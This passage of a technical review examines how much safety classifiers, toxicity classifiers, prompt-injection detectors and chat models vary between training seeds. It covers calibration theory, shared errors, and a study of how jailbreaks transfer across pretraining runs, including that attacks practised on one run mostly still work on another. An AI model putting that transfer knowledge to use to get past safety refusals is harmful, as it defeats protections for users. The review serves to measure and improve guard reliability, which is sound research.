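For each input x, let q(x) be the share of all possible runs that flag it. This average vote is calibrated if, for every value of q, a share q of the inputs with that value are harmful. For example, of the messages that 30% of runs flag, 30% must be harmful. If the average vote is calibrated, the theorem implies that the expected disagreement between two independent runs equals the expected error of one run.

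The proof for two labels takes the inputs with the same value of q together. Two runs disagree on such an input if the first flags it and the second does not, or the reverse. The probability is

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

By calibration, a share q of these inputs is harmful, and a run misses each of them with probability 1 − q. The remaining share, 1 − q, is harmless, and a run flags each of them with probability q. The expected error is therefore

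q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

The error rate and the disagreement rate are equal for every value of q, so they are also equal on average over all inputs. Among 1,000 messages that 30% of runs flag, 300 would be harmful. A typical run would miss 210 of these and flag 210 of the 700 harmless ones, making 420 errors, and two runs would disagree on 420 messages. The two rates can differ for a single message. In this group, 70% of runs misjudge a given harmful message, while two runs disagree about it 42% of the time.

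When the disagreement rate d equals the error rate e, any two runs share half their errors. The two guards with 109 errors each would then disagree on about 109 inputs, and both would flag about 135 of the 244 inputs that at least one of them flags.

Jiang and colleagues tested the result on small photographs from CIFAR-10. Networks that differed only in the order of the training examples had an average error of 33.5% and an average disagreement of 30.2%. Networks that differed only in their starting weights had an average error of 33.7% and an average disagreement of 30.7%. Summers and Dinneen's image classifiers also fit the result, with an error of about 10% and a disagreement of 10.7%.

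In two studies, fine-tuned language models disagreed much less often than they were wrong. Zhou and colleagues' models had an error rate of 15% but disagreed on only 5% of questions, and McCoy's 100 BERT models were wrong on about 16% of the standard test but disagreed on 6.9%. Most guards are also fine-tuned language models, so their disagreement may be well below their error rate too.

In the proof, if a share r of the inputs in a group is harmful instead of q, the error exceeds the disagreement by (r − q)(1 − 2q). Suppose no run flags any message in a group, but 2% of the messages are harmful. Then q = 0 and r = 0.02, so every run has an error rate of 2% on the group and the runs never disagree. Mistakes that all runs share therefore add to the error but not to the disagreement. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) point out in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction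 variability* that models can agree and all be wrong. Lockfisch and colleagues found that their runs consistently misclassified some chest X-rays.

Jiang and colleagues proposed using disagreement to estimate error without labels, which would be attractive for live traffic. The gap between disagreement and error is at most a measure of how far the average vote is from calibration, but computing that measure requires labels. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, call the proposal circular for this reason, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Kirsch and Gal also tested 25 image classifiers and found that calibration was worse on inputs with more disagreement and worsened overall under distribution shift. Error still rose almost in line with disagreement, so disagreement can be a useful warning sign, although 2% disagreement on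 live traffic does not establish a 2% error rate.

### Whether the variation is harmless

Jordan uses the same calibration condition to argue that we should expect runs to vary. If every run gave the same labels, either all runs or none would flag a given message. Calibration would then require every flagged message to be harmful and every unflagged message to be harmless, which means the runs would make no errors. So if the average vote is calibrated and the runs do make errors, they must differ.

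The argument also predicts how much test scores will vary. On an input that a share q of runs flag, the variance of a run's correctness is q(1 − q), which is half the probability that two runs disagree. Under calibration, average disagreement equals e, so the average variance per input is e/2. If errors on different inputs are independent, the variance of the score on n inputs is about

e/(2n)

For guards with an error rate of 10% and a test set of 2,000 messages, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. Jordan checked it on 511 two-label tasks made from CIFAR-10, and it predicted the spread almost perfectly (R² = 0.996).

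The formula assumes that all runs have the same true accuracy, meaning accuracy on the whole population of inputs from which the test set was drawn. To estimate how much true accuracy varies, Jordan compared the spread of scores on the ten-label CIFAR-10 test with the spread that independent errors would produce. The observed standard deviation was 0.149 percentage points, compared with 0.145 for independent errors. This small excess corresponds to a standard deviation of only 0.033 points in true accuracy. Errors on individual photographs were also nearly independent. For example, 36.2% of runs got one photograph right and 60.7% got another right, so independence predicts that 22.0% would get both right, and 21.8% did. A run that does badly on some photographs is therefore about average on the rest.

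An earlier version of the paper, *Calibrated Chaos* (Jordan, 2023), describes the variance as "harmless and inevitable" in its subtitle. The variance is inevitable only if the models' average vote is calibrated. A linear model with a penalty on large weights has a single best solution, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 varied by less than 0.01 points between runs. The average vote of neural networks has been observed to be calibrated, which would be impossible if the networks did not vary, but calibration does not cause the variation.

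"Harmless" refers to average performance. A developer choosing between two such runs gains almost nothing by picking the one with the better test score. But if a guard blocks a message that another seed would have let through, the sender may have a complaint that average accuracy does not resolve. *Why are there many equally good models?* (2026) makes this point about bail, medical treatment and loans, where the outcome may depend on which of several equally good models someone happened to choose. Gomez and colleagues compare a moderation model to a judge who flips a coin, and object to the procedure even when the result is legally correct.

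Creel and Hellman, whom Lockfisch and colleagues cite, argue that an isolated arbitrary decision is not inherently a moral problem unless the person has some other right to a non-arbitrary one. Lockfisch and colleagues think patients have such a right, and Gomez and colleagues argue that restrictions on speech must follow rules. Both positions are compatible with Jordan's measurements, since the dispute is about what a person is owed, not how many errors a model makes.

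Gomez and colleagues found that runs conflicted even on messages that human annotators had judged unanimously. This weakens one possible defence of leaving the decision to chance, which is that runs split only where the evidence is balanced. Calibration doesn't establish that defence either. If the vote is calibrated, half of the messages flagged by half the runs are harmful, but a careful reader might still be able to tell which ones.

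When harm is rare, the miss rate can also vary much more than accuracy. If 1% of inputs are harmful and the false alarm rate is fixed, a standard deviation of 3.3 points in the miss rate produces one of only 0.033 points in accuracy. The miss rate could vary even more for the same variation in accuracy if false alarms fell as misses rose. Jordan's experiments used photo datasets without such a rare class, so they do not show how much a guard's miss rate varies.

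Jordan's own results limit the claim further, because true accuracy varies much more between runs under distribution shift. Across 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, its standard deviation was 0.034 points on the standard validation photographs and 0.071 on a newer set meant to match them, but 0.179 on ObjectNet and 0.257 on sketches. Jordan calls this larger variation a caveat to the paper's title. A run's accuracy on sketches barely predicted its accuracy on ObjectNet, so no one seed did best everywhere. A quarter of a point is still small, but the variation can be far larger, as it was for McCoy's models on sentences with subject and object swapped.

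The other exception is unstable training, which Jordan found by fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The estimated standard deviation of true accuracy across seeds was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. The 15% of smaller models with the best validation scores beat the average on the test set by only 0.09 points, so picking the best seed barely helped. Larger models with good validation scores also did well on the test set, which showed that some seeds really were better. A developer with several runs of a guard can check for this by splitting the test set in half and seeing whether the same runs do best on both halves.

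## Measured disagreement in toxicity and guard classifiers

Gomez and colleagues measured disagreement among safety classifiers most directly, by comparing the labels that retrained toxicity classifiers gave to each text. Papers on guard models for chatbots mostly report how much an average score varies over a few seeds, which is weaker evidence of disagreement.

### Forty runs of one toxicity classifier

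To imitate a company building a moderation tool, Gomez and colleagues tested eight popular toxicity classifiers from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in January 2024, chose the two most accurate, and repeated the fine-tuning of each with new seeds. They trained the first, which has 355 million parameters, on 4,601 statements from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about social groups. They trained the second, which has 124 million parameters, on 100,000 online comments from the Jigsaw collection.

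They trained the first model 40 times and the second 20 times, then dropped the runs whose training error was too high, which left 35 and 16. The remaining runs were similar in accuracy. All 40 runs of the first model, including the five dropped, scored between 83.4% and 86.8% on held-out ToxiGen statements.

The researchers tested both models on four datasets. ToxiGen and Social Bias Frames contain mostly implicit toxicity, without slurs or swearing. DynaHate contains texts designed to fool classifiers, and three annotators labelled each text in HateXplain.

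| Test set | ToxiGen-trained: pairwise disagreement | ToxiGen-trained: arbitrariness | Jigsaw-trained: pairwise disagreement | Jigsaw-trained: arbitrariness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 6.8% | 28.6% | 4.3% | 15.4% |
| DynaHate | 8.4% | 34.1% | 6.0% | 21.8% |
| Social Bias Frames | 8.7% | 34.4% | 7.2% | 24.4% |
| HateExplain | 8.4% | 31.9% | 8.5% | 26.6% |
| All four | 8.3% | 34.2% | 6.9% | 23.9% |

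Two ToxiGen-trained runs picked at random disagree on 8.3% of the texts, but the 35 runs are not unanimous on 34.2%. The second figure is about four times the first because, in most conflicts, only a few runs differ from the majority. On a text with any conflict, a random pair disagrees about 24% of the time (8.3/34.2). A split of 5 runs against 30 would give about that rate, and Gomez and colleagues likewise describe the average split as 14% against 86%. Because real splits vary from text to text, the average minority is somewhat larger than 14%, but it cannot exceed 24%.

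A company that trained this classifier once would usually get the majority label, even on a contested text. But for about a third of the texts, at least one other seed would have reversed the decision.

Part of the gap in arbitrariness between the two models arises because they had different numbers of runs, 35 and 16. Their pairwise disagreement rates are closer, at 8.3% and 6.9%.

The choice of margin made little difference for the first model. When Gomez and colleagues kept all 40 runs, arbitrariness rose by at most 1.5 percentage points on any of the four test sets.

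Whether the runs had trained on the texts mattered far more. A fifth collection, WikiDetox, was part of the Jigsaw training data. With every run included, pairs of Jigsaw-trained runs disagreed on 1.3% of its comments, compared with 6.3% for pairs of ToxiGen-trained runs, which had not trained on it. A developer who measures disagreement on training examples will therefore greatly underestimate disagreement on new text.

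### Which texts the runs disagree on

The collections record which social group each text targets. The ToxiGen-trained runs conflicted on 35% of anti-LGBTQ texts and about 30% of misogynist or misandrist ones. The Jigsaw-trained runs showed a wider gap between groups, with arbitrariness more than twice as high on racist texts as on misogynist or misandrist ones. In another passage, Gomez and colleagues report 38% for texts about race and 20% for misogynist or misandrist texts, without naming the model. These figures differ slightly from the others, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

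The groups here are the targets of the texts, and the data do not show whose posts a moderator would remove. Some of the gap may also reflect difficulty, since runs have more room to disagree about texts they often misclassify. Gomez and colleagues regard unequal arbitrariness as discriminatory even if it can be explained.

They also checked whether the runs disagree only on texts where people disagree. They used WikiDetox and a second dataset, Measuring Hate Speech, which both include each annotator's labels. They called a text clear if all its annotators gave the same label and unclear otherwise. The runs disagreed more often on unclear texts, even though the training data did not include information about where annotators had differed. This suggests that some texts are hard for both people and models.

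But the runs also disagreed on many clear texts, and in each case at least one run contradicted every annotator. The evidence is stronger for WikiDetox, where at least eight people labelled each comment. Some texts in Measuring Hate Speech have only one annotator and so count as clear automatically, even if a second annotator might have disagreed.

### Most errors are shared

These conflicts make up a small part of the classifiers' mistakes. The share of one run's errors that another run repeats is 1 − d/(2e), where d is pairwise disagreement and e is the error rate. Gomez and colleagues do not report this share, but they give the retrained runs' disagreement on all four test sets and the accuracy of the published model they used as a reference. The estimates below use these figures and assume that the ToxiGen-trained runs were as accurate as the reference model.

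| Test set | Reference model's accuracy | Disagreement if errors were unrelated | Measured disagreement | Share of errors repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 83.4% | 28% | 6.8% | 80% |
| HateExplain | 67.8% | 44% | 8.4% | 87% |
| Social Bias Frames | 64.1% | 46% | 8.7% | 88% |
| DynaHate | 58.1% | 49% | 8.4% | 90% |

The assumption has only a small effect on the estimates. On ToxiGen, the runs averaged 85.0% accuracy, which lowers the estimate from 80% to 77%. If the runs were 65% accurate on DynaHate, the estimate would fall from 90% to 88%. The same calculation for the Jigsaw-trained runs gives between 88% and 94%, depending on the test set.

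Of 1,000 DynaHate texts, each run would misclassify about 419. Another run would also misclassify 377 of those and get the other 42 right. The runs therefore agreed on more than 91% of texts, but they were only slightly more accurate than a program that called everything harmless. Such a program would be about 56% accurate, almost as accurate as the reference model, because about 44% of the texts are toxic.

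Disagreement would also have been a weak signal of these errors. The reference model's error rate rose from 17% on ToxiGen to 42% on DynaHate, while disagreement between runs rose only from 6.8% to 8.4%. A vote among the runs could not correct the errors they share.

### Average scores and individual answers

Zhou and colleagues, whose five runs disagreed on about 5% of yes-or-no reading questions, also tested 12 other general language tasks. They took the tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE, two standard collections, and used RoBERTa-large, a language model from the same family as the two toxicity classifiers. The table compares the reading questions with three other yes-or-no tasks. The values in the last column are again calculated with the formula for shared errors, this time using the runs' own accuracy.

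| Task | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between runs (points) | Pairwise disagreement | Share of errors repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do two questions mean the same? | 92.0% | 0.07 | 4.0% | 75% |
| Does a sentence answer a question? | 94.5% | 0.16 | 3.2% | 71% |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | 85.1% | 0.24 | 5.2% | 83% |
| Does a word have the same meaning in two sentences? | 68.4% | 2.83 | 20.9% | 67% |

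On the first task, the five runs had almost the same accuracy, but any two of them still disagreed on one in 25 question pairs. On the second task, the runs varied more in accuracy but disagreed less. This can happen because a larger test set reduces chance variation in accuracy but not how often the runs disagree.

On a few other tasks, the standard deviation exceeded 12 points, so disagreement there partly reflects some runs being much worse than others. Zhou and colleagues also tested the common belief that 42 is a lucky seed, and found no seed that did best across tasks. Tasks with more training examples tended to have higher agreement, but the correlation was only 0.41 over the 13 tasks.

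### What a steady F1 score leaves open

Papers on guard models usually report an F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms in one number. If a hit is a harmful input that the guard flags, then

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

A guard with 90 hits, 10 misses and 18 false alarms has an F1 of 0.865, and so does one with 80 hits, 20 misses and 5 false alarms. The second guard misses twice as many harmful messages but raises fewer than a third as many false alarms.

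Most published seed results for guards report how much a score such as F1 varies across seeds. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, describe ARBITER, an 8-billion-parameter guard that writes one argument that the prompt is safe and another that it is unsafe before choosing a label. They trained it separately on each of three datasets, with three seeds per dataset, and tested every version on all three datasets. The standard deviation of F1 across seeds was between 0.10 and 1.08 percentage points, and they conclude that ARBITER is stable.

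That conclusion holds for the average score, but with some caution, because a standard deviation calculated from three runs is very imprecise. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate.

The F1 scores do not show whether the runs flag the same prompts. The version trained on the WildGuardMix dataset missed 13.7% of harmful prompts in that dataset's test set and flagged 6.2% of harmless ones. Two runs with these rates would have the same F1, but they could disagree on up to 27% of the harmful prompts and up to 12% of the harmless ones. If each run missed 80% of the harmful prompts the other missed, matching the overlap in the toxicity classifiers' errors on ToxiGen, they would disagree on about 5% of harmful prompts.

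ARBITER also lists the words in a prompt that led it to label the prompt unsafe. Islam and colleagues scored these lists against human-readable reference annotations. These scores usually varied more across seeds than the label scores did, with a standard deviation of up to 2.3 points, so the stated reasons for a decision may depend more on the seed than the decision does.

*Semalith v1.4* (Addagada, 2026) reports an even smaller spread for a guard with 184 million parameters and 22 labels. Three runs of the previous version, 1.3, had F1 scores of 0.8735, 0.8746 and 0.8758, averaged over the labels. This is the weakest evidence among the guard results, because the developer is describing his own licensed product and the figures come from validation data.

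The results for version 1.4 itself come from a single seed. They include no false alarms on 208 harmless prompts for AI agents, with a 95% confidence interval that extends to 1.8%. That interval covers chance in the choice of test prompts but not variation between seeds, so a run with another seed could have a different false alarm rate on the same prompts.

### False alarms vary more than F1

In two other papers, false alarm rates varied far more across seeds than F1 did. In the first, *TRACE*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a detector that reads a chat model's internal activations while the model writes its reply. They trained the detector with three seeds and kept the threshold at 0.5. The table shows the averages and standard deviations, in per cent, for replies by Qwen3-8B.

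| Test set | F1 | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 83.8 ± 0.4 | 3.5 ± 1.3 |
| S-Eval | 93.0 ± 1.1 | 6.1 ± 2.8 |

The paper's main results come from one of these seeds, 42. On S-Eval, that run falsely flagged 8.8% of safe replies, while the reported average implies a mean of about 4.7% for the other two runs. On WildGuard, the corresponding figures are 5.0% and 2.8%, or roughly 72 and 40 false alarms among 1,441 safe replies. The main results therefore show nearly twice the average false-alarm rate of the other two runs, although seed 42's F1 score differed from theirs by only about half a point on each test set.

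The detector's ranking of replies hardly changed across runs. A randomly chosen harmful reply scored higher than a randomly chosen safe one about 98% of the time, with a standard deviation of only about 0.1 points. The most likely explanation is that the seed moved many scores up or down together, so a fixed threshold of 0.5 was stricter in some runs than in others. An operator could correct for this by tuning the threshold for each run.

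Changing the seed also changed how Garg and colleagues split the data into training and validation sets, which may have added to the variation between these runs. But all three runs used the same learned catalogue of activation patterns, and retraining it with each seed might have increased the spread.

The larger effects appear in a test of prompt-injection detectors, guards that look for text meant to override a chatbot's instructions, such as a hidden command in a web page. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained two neural detectors, based on the small language models DistilBERT and DeBERTa-v3, with five seeds each. On the standard test, F1 averaged 98.3% for DistilBERT and 98.8% for DeBERTa, with standard deviations below 0.2 points. A third detector, a linear model based on word counts, was identical every time.

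Shire and Kim tuned each run's threshold to maximize F1 on validation data. The linear detector's threshold was 0.518 in every run. DistilBERT's ranged from 0.112 to 0.664, and the five DeBERTa thresholds were 0.01, 0.108, 0.152, 0.444 and 0.904.

The threshold itself, however, had little effect on most decisions. The neural detectors gave most inputs scores close to 0 or 1, so almost any threshold in between produced nearly the same F1, and tiny differences determined which one had the highest. In one DeBERTa run, only about 5% of a difficult set of harmless prompts scored between 0.1 and 0.9, so moving the threshold from one value to the other would have changed few labels.

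The scores varied more, especially on inputs unlike the training data. The table shows false alarm rates on harmless prompts at a fixed threshold of 0.5, as percentages with standard deviations across seeds.

| Harmless prompts | DistilBERT | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 2.5 ± 0.5 | 1.2 ± 0.1 |
| Security-related, from public collections | 46.1 ± 6.4 | 31.4 ± 5.3 |
| Security-related, written for the test | 48.4 ± 7.9 | 48.1 ± 8.6 |
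| Difficult prompts in unusual formats | 78.3 ± 9.6 | 81.1 ± 6.2 |

DistilBERT falsely flagged 25.4% of harmless legal texts, with a standard deviation of 19.8 points. It also missed 56.5% of attacks phrased in the language of computer code, with a standard deviation of 15.1 points. Neither problem was visible in the standard F1 score, which was nearly the same for every seed.

These test sets deliberately concentrate difficult inputs, so the rates are much higher than an operator should expect on ordinary traffic. The rates also combine a failure common to every run with variation between seeds. Every run flagged far too many security-related prompts, so a better seed would have reduced the problem but not solved it. For each run, Shire and Kim searched for the threshold that gave the fewest false alarms on prompts from public collections while keeping F1 at 95% or more. For DistilBERT,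 the lowest achievable false-alarm rate ranged from 12.3% to 38.8% across runs.

### A minimum for disagreement between guards

Shire and Kim report averages, but a large enough gap between two runs' averages guarantees that they disagree on some individual inputs. The best DistilBERT run flagged 12.3% of the 872 harmless prompts and the worst flagged 38.8%, each at its own best threshold, so the worst run must have flagged at least 231 prompts (26.5%) that the best run let through.

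The result is similar for the legal texts at a single threshold. Five rates with a standard deviation of 19.8 points must include two that are at least 28 points apart, so at least one pair of DistilBERT runs disagreed on 28% or more of the harmless legal texts.

These minimums apply to small detectors on difficult inputs and to the pairs of runs that differed most, so they are not comparable with the 8.3% average disagreement among toxicity classifiers. They still show that guards with nearly the same F1 on a standard test can disagree on a large share of other inputs.

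### Seeds and claimed improvements

Variation between seeds also affects whether a change to a guard counts as an improvement. Shire and Kim added 419 harmless security-related prompts to the training data and retrained both detectors with the same five seeds. False alarms on the prompts written for the test almost disappeared, falling from 48.1% to 0.1% for DeBERTa. On prompts from public collections, DeBERTa's false alarm rate stayed at 31%, while DistilBERT's fell from 46.1% to 39.0%.

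Shire and Kim call DistilBERT's improvement suggestive because the reduction varied so much from seed to seed that a test across the five pairs of runs gave a p-value of 0.13, too high to rule out chance. Resampling the test prompts gave a 95% interval of 5.8 to 8.4 points for the reduction, but that interval reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. With one seed, they could have calculated only this interval, and the improvement would have looked well established.

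### Measuring guard models input by input

These four guard papers report seed results as averages over test sets, so they do not show how often two runs of a guard based on a large language model disagree on the same input. Measuring this would require repeating the design of Gomez and colleagues with such a guard. A developer would fine-tune it perhaps 20 times with the same pretrained weights, data split and settings, changing only the seed, which would give 190 pairs of runs to compare.

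The developer would need to save every run's score for every input and classify the inputs twice, first with one threshold for all runs and then with a separate threshold for each run, tuned so that all runs have the same false alarm rate on validation data. If disagreement fell sharply with separate thresholds, most of it would come from scores that had shifted together, as seems to have happened with the detector of Garg and colleagues. Any remaining disagreement would mean that the runs rank inputs differently.

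A guard such as ARBITER, which writes text before its label, also needs a check for sampling randomness. The developer would turn off sampling and run each trained guard twice on the same inputs. If a guard's labels differed between the two runs, the training seed could not be the cause.

A test of seed-to-seed disagreement should report results for harmful and harmless prompts separately, and it would need many harmful ones. If two runs disagree on about 5% of harmful prompts, measuring that rate to within one percentage point takes around 1,800 harmful prompts. Some of the prompts should come from sources unlike the training data, where Shire and Kim's detectors varied most. Several people should label each prompt independently so the developer can separate borderline cases from clear mistakes.

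Measuring seed-to-seed disagreement does not always take much compute. The ToxiGen runs took about 80 minutes each on one graphics processor. Larger guards take more compute to train, but Islam and colleagues have already trained three runs of ARBITER on each of three datasets. Comparing the labels from those runs would give a first estimate of disagreement for a guard with 8 billion parameters, without new training.

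## Whether the classifiers share a pretrained base model

Most guard models are fine-tuned from a pretrained base model, so a new fine-tuning seed changes only the last stage of training. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 was fine-tuned from Meta's Llama 3.1 and WildGuard from Mistral-7B. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) lists Mistral-7B as the base of a third guard, MD-Judge, so guards from different developers can share a pretraining run.

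When Gomez and colleagues retrained toxicity classifiers, they also kept the base model fixed, so their disagreement rates leave out any randomness from pretraining. That randomness matters when a developer moves a guard to a new base model. But a new base usually differs in size and training data as well, so isolating the effect of the seed requires pretraining the same model several times. Few researchers have the computing resources to do this. For *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained BERT 25 times, and each run took about four and a half days on 16 specialised chips. For *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) added 45 pretraining runs, of models with up to 410 million parameters, to an existing set of language models.

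### Chat models from 75 pretraining runs

The largest experiment on safety behaviour used chat models instead of guards. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, October 2026) compared which jailbreaks worked on each model. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a chat model answer a request it would normally refuse.

Chang and colleagues started from DataDecide, a collection of language models from the research institute Ai2. Ai2 had pretrained three 1-billion-parameter models with different seeds on each of 25 data recipes, which differ in their text sources, filtering and mixing. Chang and colleagues gave all 75 base models the same post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They post-trained each base model twice, using seeds that changed only the order of the training examples,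 which produced 150 chat models.

Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. WildGuard labelled every answer as a refusal or not, and a model's score on a prompt was the share of its coherent answers that were not refusals. For each pair of models, Chang and colleagues calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 means that the scores rise and fall together in an exact linear relationship, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

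Scores based on 20 answers are noisy. A model that refuses a prompt half the time might refuse 8 times in one set of 20 and 12 times in another, so even two identical models would have a correlation below 1. To remove this effect, Chang and colleagues split each model's answers into two halves and correlated the scores from one half with those from the other. If that correlation is h, the reliability of the scores from all 20 answers is

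ρ = 2h/(1 + h)

For two models a and b with a measured correlation of r, the corrected correlation is

r/√(ρₐρ_b)

In one group of twelve models, reliability was around 0.945. Models from the same pretraining run had a measured correlation of 0.930, and dividing that by the reliability gives 0.930/0.945 = 0.984.

The table gives the averages over all 25 recipes. The last column is the squared correlation, or the share of the variation in one model's scores that is predictable from the other's.

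| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | Predictable variation |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 | 97% |
| Data recipe, but not the run | 0.811 | 66% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 61% |

A new pretraining run on the same data lowered the correlation by 0.173. Changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The three kinds of pair ranked in the same order in all 25 recipes.

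The data recipe mattered more for how often a model failed to refuse. Chang and colleagues attribute 49% of the variation in the models' average non-refusal rates to the data recipe, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the post-training seed. These shares are imprecise, with a 95% interval of 12% to 70% for the data recipe.

Separate runs also agree partly because some jailbreaks work on almost any model and some requests are easy for all models to refuse. Chang and colleagues could estimate these common effects on 1,212 of the prompts, which combined 300 requests with 91 attack templates. On these prompts, the correlation between models was 0.210 higher when they came from the same pretraining run than when they came from different runs on the same data. When the researchers subtracted the average effect of each template and request, the difference grew to 0.525.

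The remaining differences are consistent enough to identify which pretraining run a model came from. Chang and colleagues took one model from each of the 75 pretraining runs and searched the models with the other post-training seed for the one with the most similar scores. The best match came from the same pretraining run all 75 times. With only 50 randomly chosen prompts, the best match still came from the same run 98% of the time. A similar test for the data recipe succeeded in 24 of 50 cases.

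### Model size, safety data and the judge

The gap also appeared in smaller models. Chang and colleagues repeated the comparison on one data recipe, with four post-training seeds per base model.

| Parameters | Same pretraining run | Different runs, same data |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.988 | 0.784 |
| 300 million | 0.981 | 0.770 |
| 1 billion | 0.985 | 0.814 |

To check that the result did not depend on one set of safety examples, they replaced the ones used in the first stage of post-training with others from different public collections. The difference between the two kinds of pair was 0.178 with the new examples and 0.175 with the original ones.

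The judge, WildGuard, was a more serious concern because it often mislabelled refusals as compliance. In a human audit of answers from the 150 models, only about 53% of the answers it labelled as non-refusals really were. Correcting for this lowers the average non-refusal rate from 52.8% to 27.8%. The errors could also inflate the correlations, since two models from the same pretraining run often write nearly identical answers and WildGuard may mislabel both.

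Two of the researchers therefore labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand, without seeing WildGuard's labels or knowing which model had written each answer. Using their labels, the correlation was 0.635 for models from the same pretraining run and 0.479 for models from different runs. Both figures are low because they come from three answers per prompt and are not corrected for noise. The difference of 0.156 has a 95% interval from 0.036 to 0.294, so WildGuard's errors are unlikely to explain the whole gap. WildGuard's labels gave a difference of 0.203 on the same answers, but the sample is too small to tell how much of that its errors added.

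### The most effective prompts mostly still work

Two models with a correlation of 0.811 can still fail on many of the same prompts. For each model, Chang and colleagues picked the tenth of the prompts that it refused least often. They used half of the model's answers to choose the prompts and the other half to measure how often it failed to refuse them, so that chance would not inflate the result. A model from another pretraining run on the same data failed to refuse these prompts only about 7% less often than the first model. The difference was about 8% for a model pretrained on different data and under 1% for one from the same pretraining run.

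These averages cover about 320 prompts each and hide larger changes on single prompts. Chang and colleagues also looked at prompts that a model failed to refuse in at least 90% of its answers. A model from another pretraining run on the same data also reached that level on 60.9% of these prompts, and a model from the same run did so on 75.0%. The 75.0% is a fairer baseline than 100%, because each prompt had only 20 answers and chance alone moves some prompts below the cut-off. The ranking of attack templates was less stable. The most effective template was the same in 67% of pairs of models from the same pretraining run but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data. An attacker who practises on a model from a different run would therefore keep most of the success rate but could easily misjudge which attack works best.

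### The same seed does not reproduce the model

A pretraining seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, so repeating a run with the same seed might be expected to give the same model. Chang and colleagues tested this by pretraining one of the DataDecide models twice more from its original seed. Both reruns began with the same weights as the original. The researchers then post-trained each with four seeds and compared the resulting chat models.

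| Pretraining runs compared | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| Original and first rerun | 0.839 |
| Original and second rerun | 0.842 |
| First and second rerun | 0.851 |
| Average for runs with different seeds | 0.814 |
| Average for models from a single run | 0.985 |

The three same-seed pairs averaged 0.844, only about 18% of the way from 0.814 to 0.985. On harmless prompts, they averaged 0.819, lower than the 0.851 average for runs with different seeds.

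Rounding differences in the graphics processors' arithmetic caused the reruns to diverge. In a short test with the same seed, code and starting weights, almost all weight matrices differed slightly between runs after one training step. After full pretraining, the first rerun's weights were 94% as far from the original run's weights as those of a run with a different seed were.

Chang and colleagues also trained one model that shared only its starting weights with one earlier run and only its data order with another, and a second model with the two swapped. The correlation was 0.822 between runs that shared just one of these factors and 0.823 between runs that shared neither. Two chat models therefore seem to fail on the same prompts because they share the particular weights that pretraining produced, which the seed alone does not determine. The reruns all repeat one seed on one data recipe,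 so the small advantage of a shared seed could differ for other seeds or recipes.

Post-training was far more reproducible. Chang and colleagues post-trained twelve models a second time from the same base weights and with the same seeds, changing only how they divided the work among processors. The weights again differed slightly, by about a quarter as much as with a new post-training seed, but the corrected correlation between the original and repeated models was 0.9999. Rounding differences have much less effect during post-training because it is shorter and starts from an already trained model.

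A guard developer who wants to be able to rebuild a model should thus keep the base model's weights. The alternative is exactly repeatable arithmetic, which Chang and colleagues did not use but is possible even for very large models. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training system of the model DeepSeek-V4 as repeatable to the last bit. But *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) cautions that the settings in PyTorch, a widely used training library, generally do not guarantee this across different types of processor or software versions. A developer who repeats the training years later on new hardware may therefore still get a different model.

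### Earlier results on ordinary tasks

Earlier studies of BERT found that fine-tuning seeds mattered more than pretraining seeds. Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, pretrained BERT models of five sizes with ten seeds per size and fine-tuned each model five times. One task was judging whether one sentence follows from another, which McCoy and colleagues also used. Sellam and colleagues ran a similar comparison with their 25 models, and also tested them on McCoy's sentence pairs with misleading word overlap.

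The table compares these results with those of Chang and colleagues. The figures are pairwise disagreement for BERT and 1 minus the corrected correlation for the chat models. The last column is the first figure divided by the second.

| Measurement | New fine-tuning seed | New pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Share from fine-tuning alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, medium-large BERT | 8.5% | 10.6% | 80% |
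| Sellam and colleagues, standard test | 6.4% | 9.9% | 65% |
| Sellam and colleagues, misleading word overlap | 11.7% | 18.1% | 65% |
| Chang and colleagues, jailbreak refusals | 0.016 | 0.189 | 8% |

The comparison is rough because the units differ, but that alone can't explain a factor of eight or more. The gap may arise because fine-tuning BERT for a task adds a classification head with random starting weights, whereas post-training the chat models added no new weights and varied only the order of the examples. It may also arise because a label can flip when a score moves slightly across a threshold, while an average over 20 answers changes only a little.

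Unusual inputs alone do not seem to explain the contrast. Sellam and colleagues found almost twice as much disagreement on the misleading sentence pairs as on the standard test, but fine-tuning accounted for the same share of it. Model size is not an obvious explanation either. Zhong and colleagues found that their largest BERT varied less with the pretraining seed than the next largest, and that the ratio of fine-tuning variance to pretraining variance grew with size.

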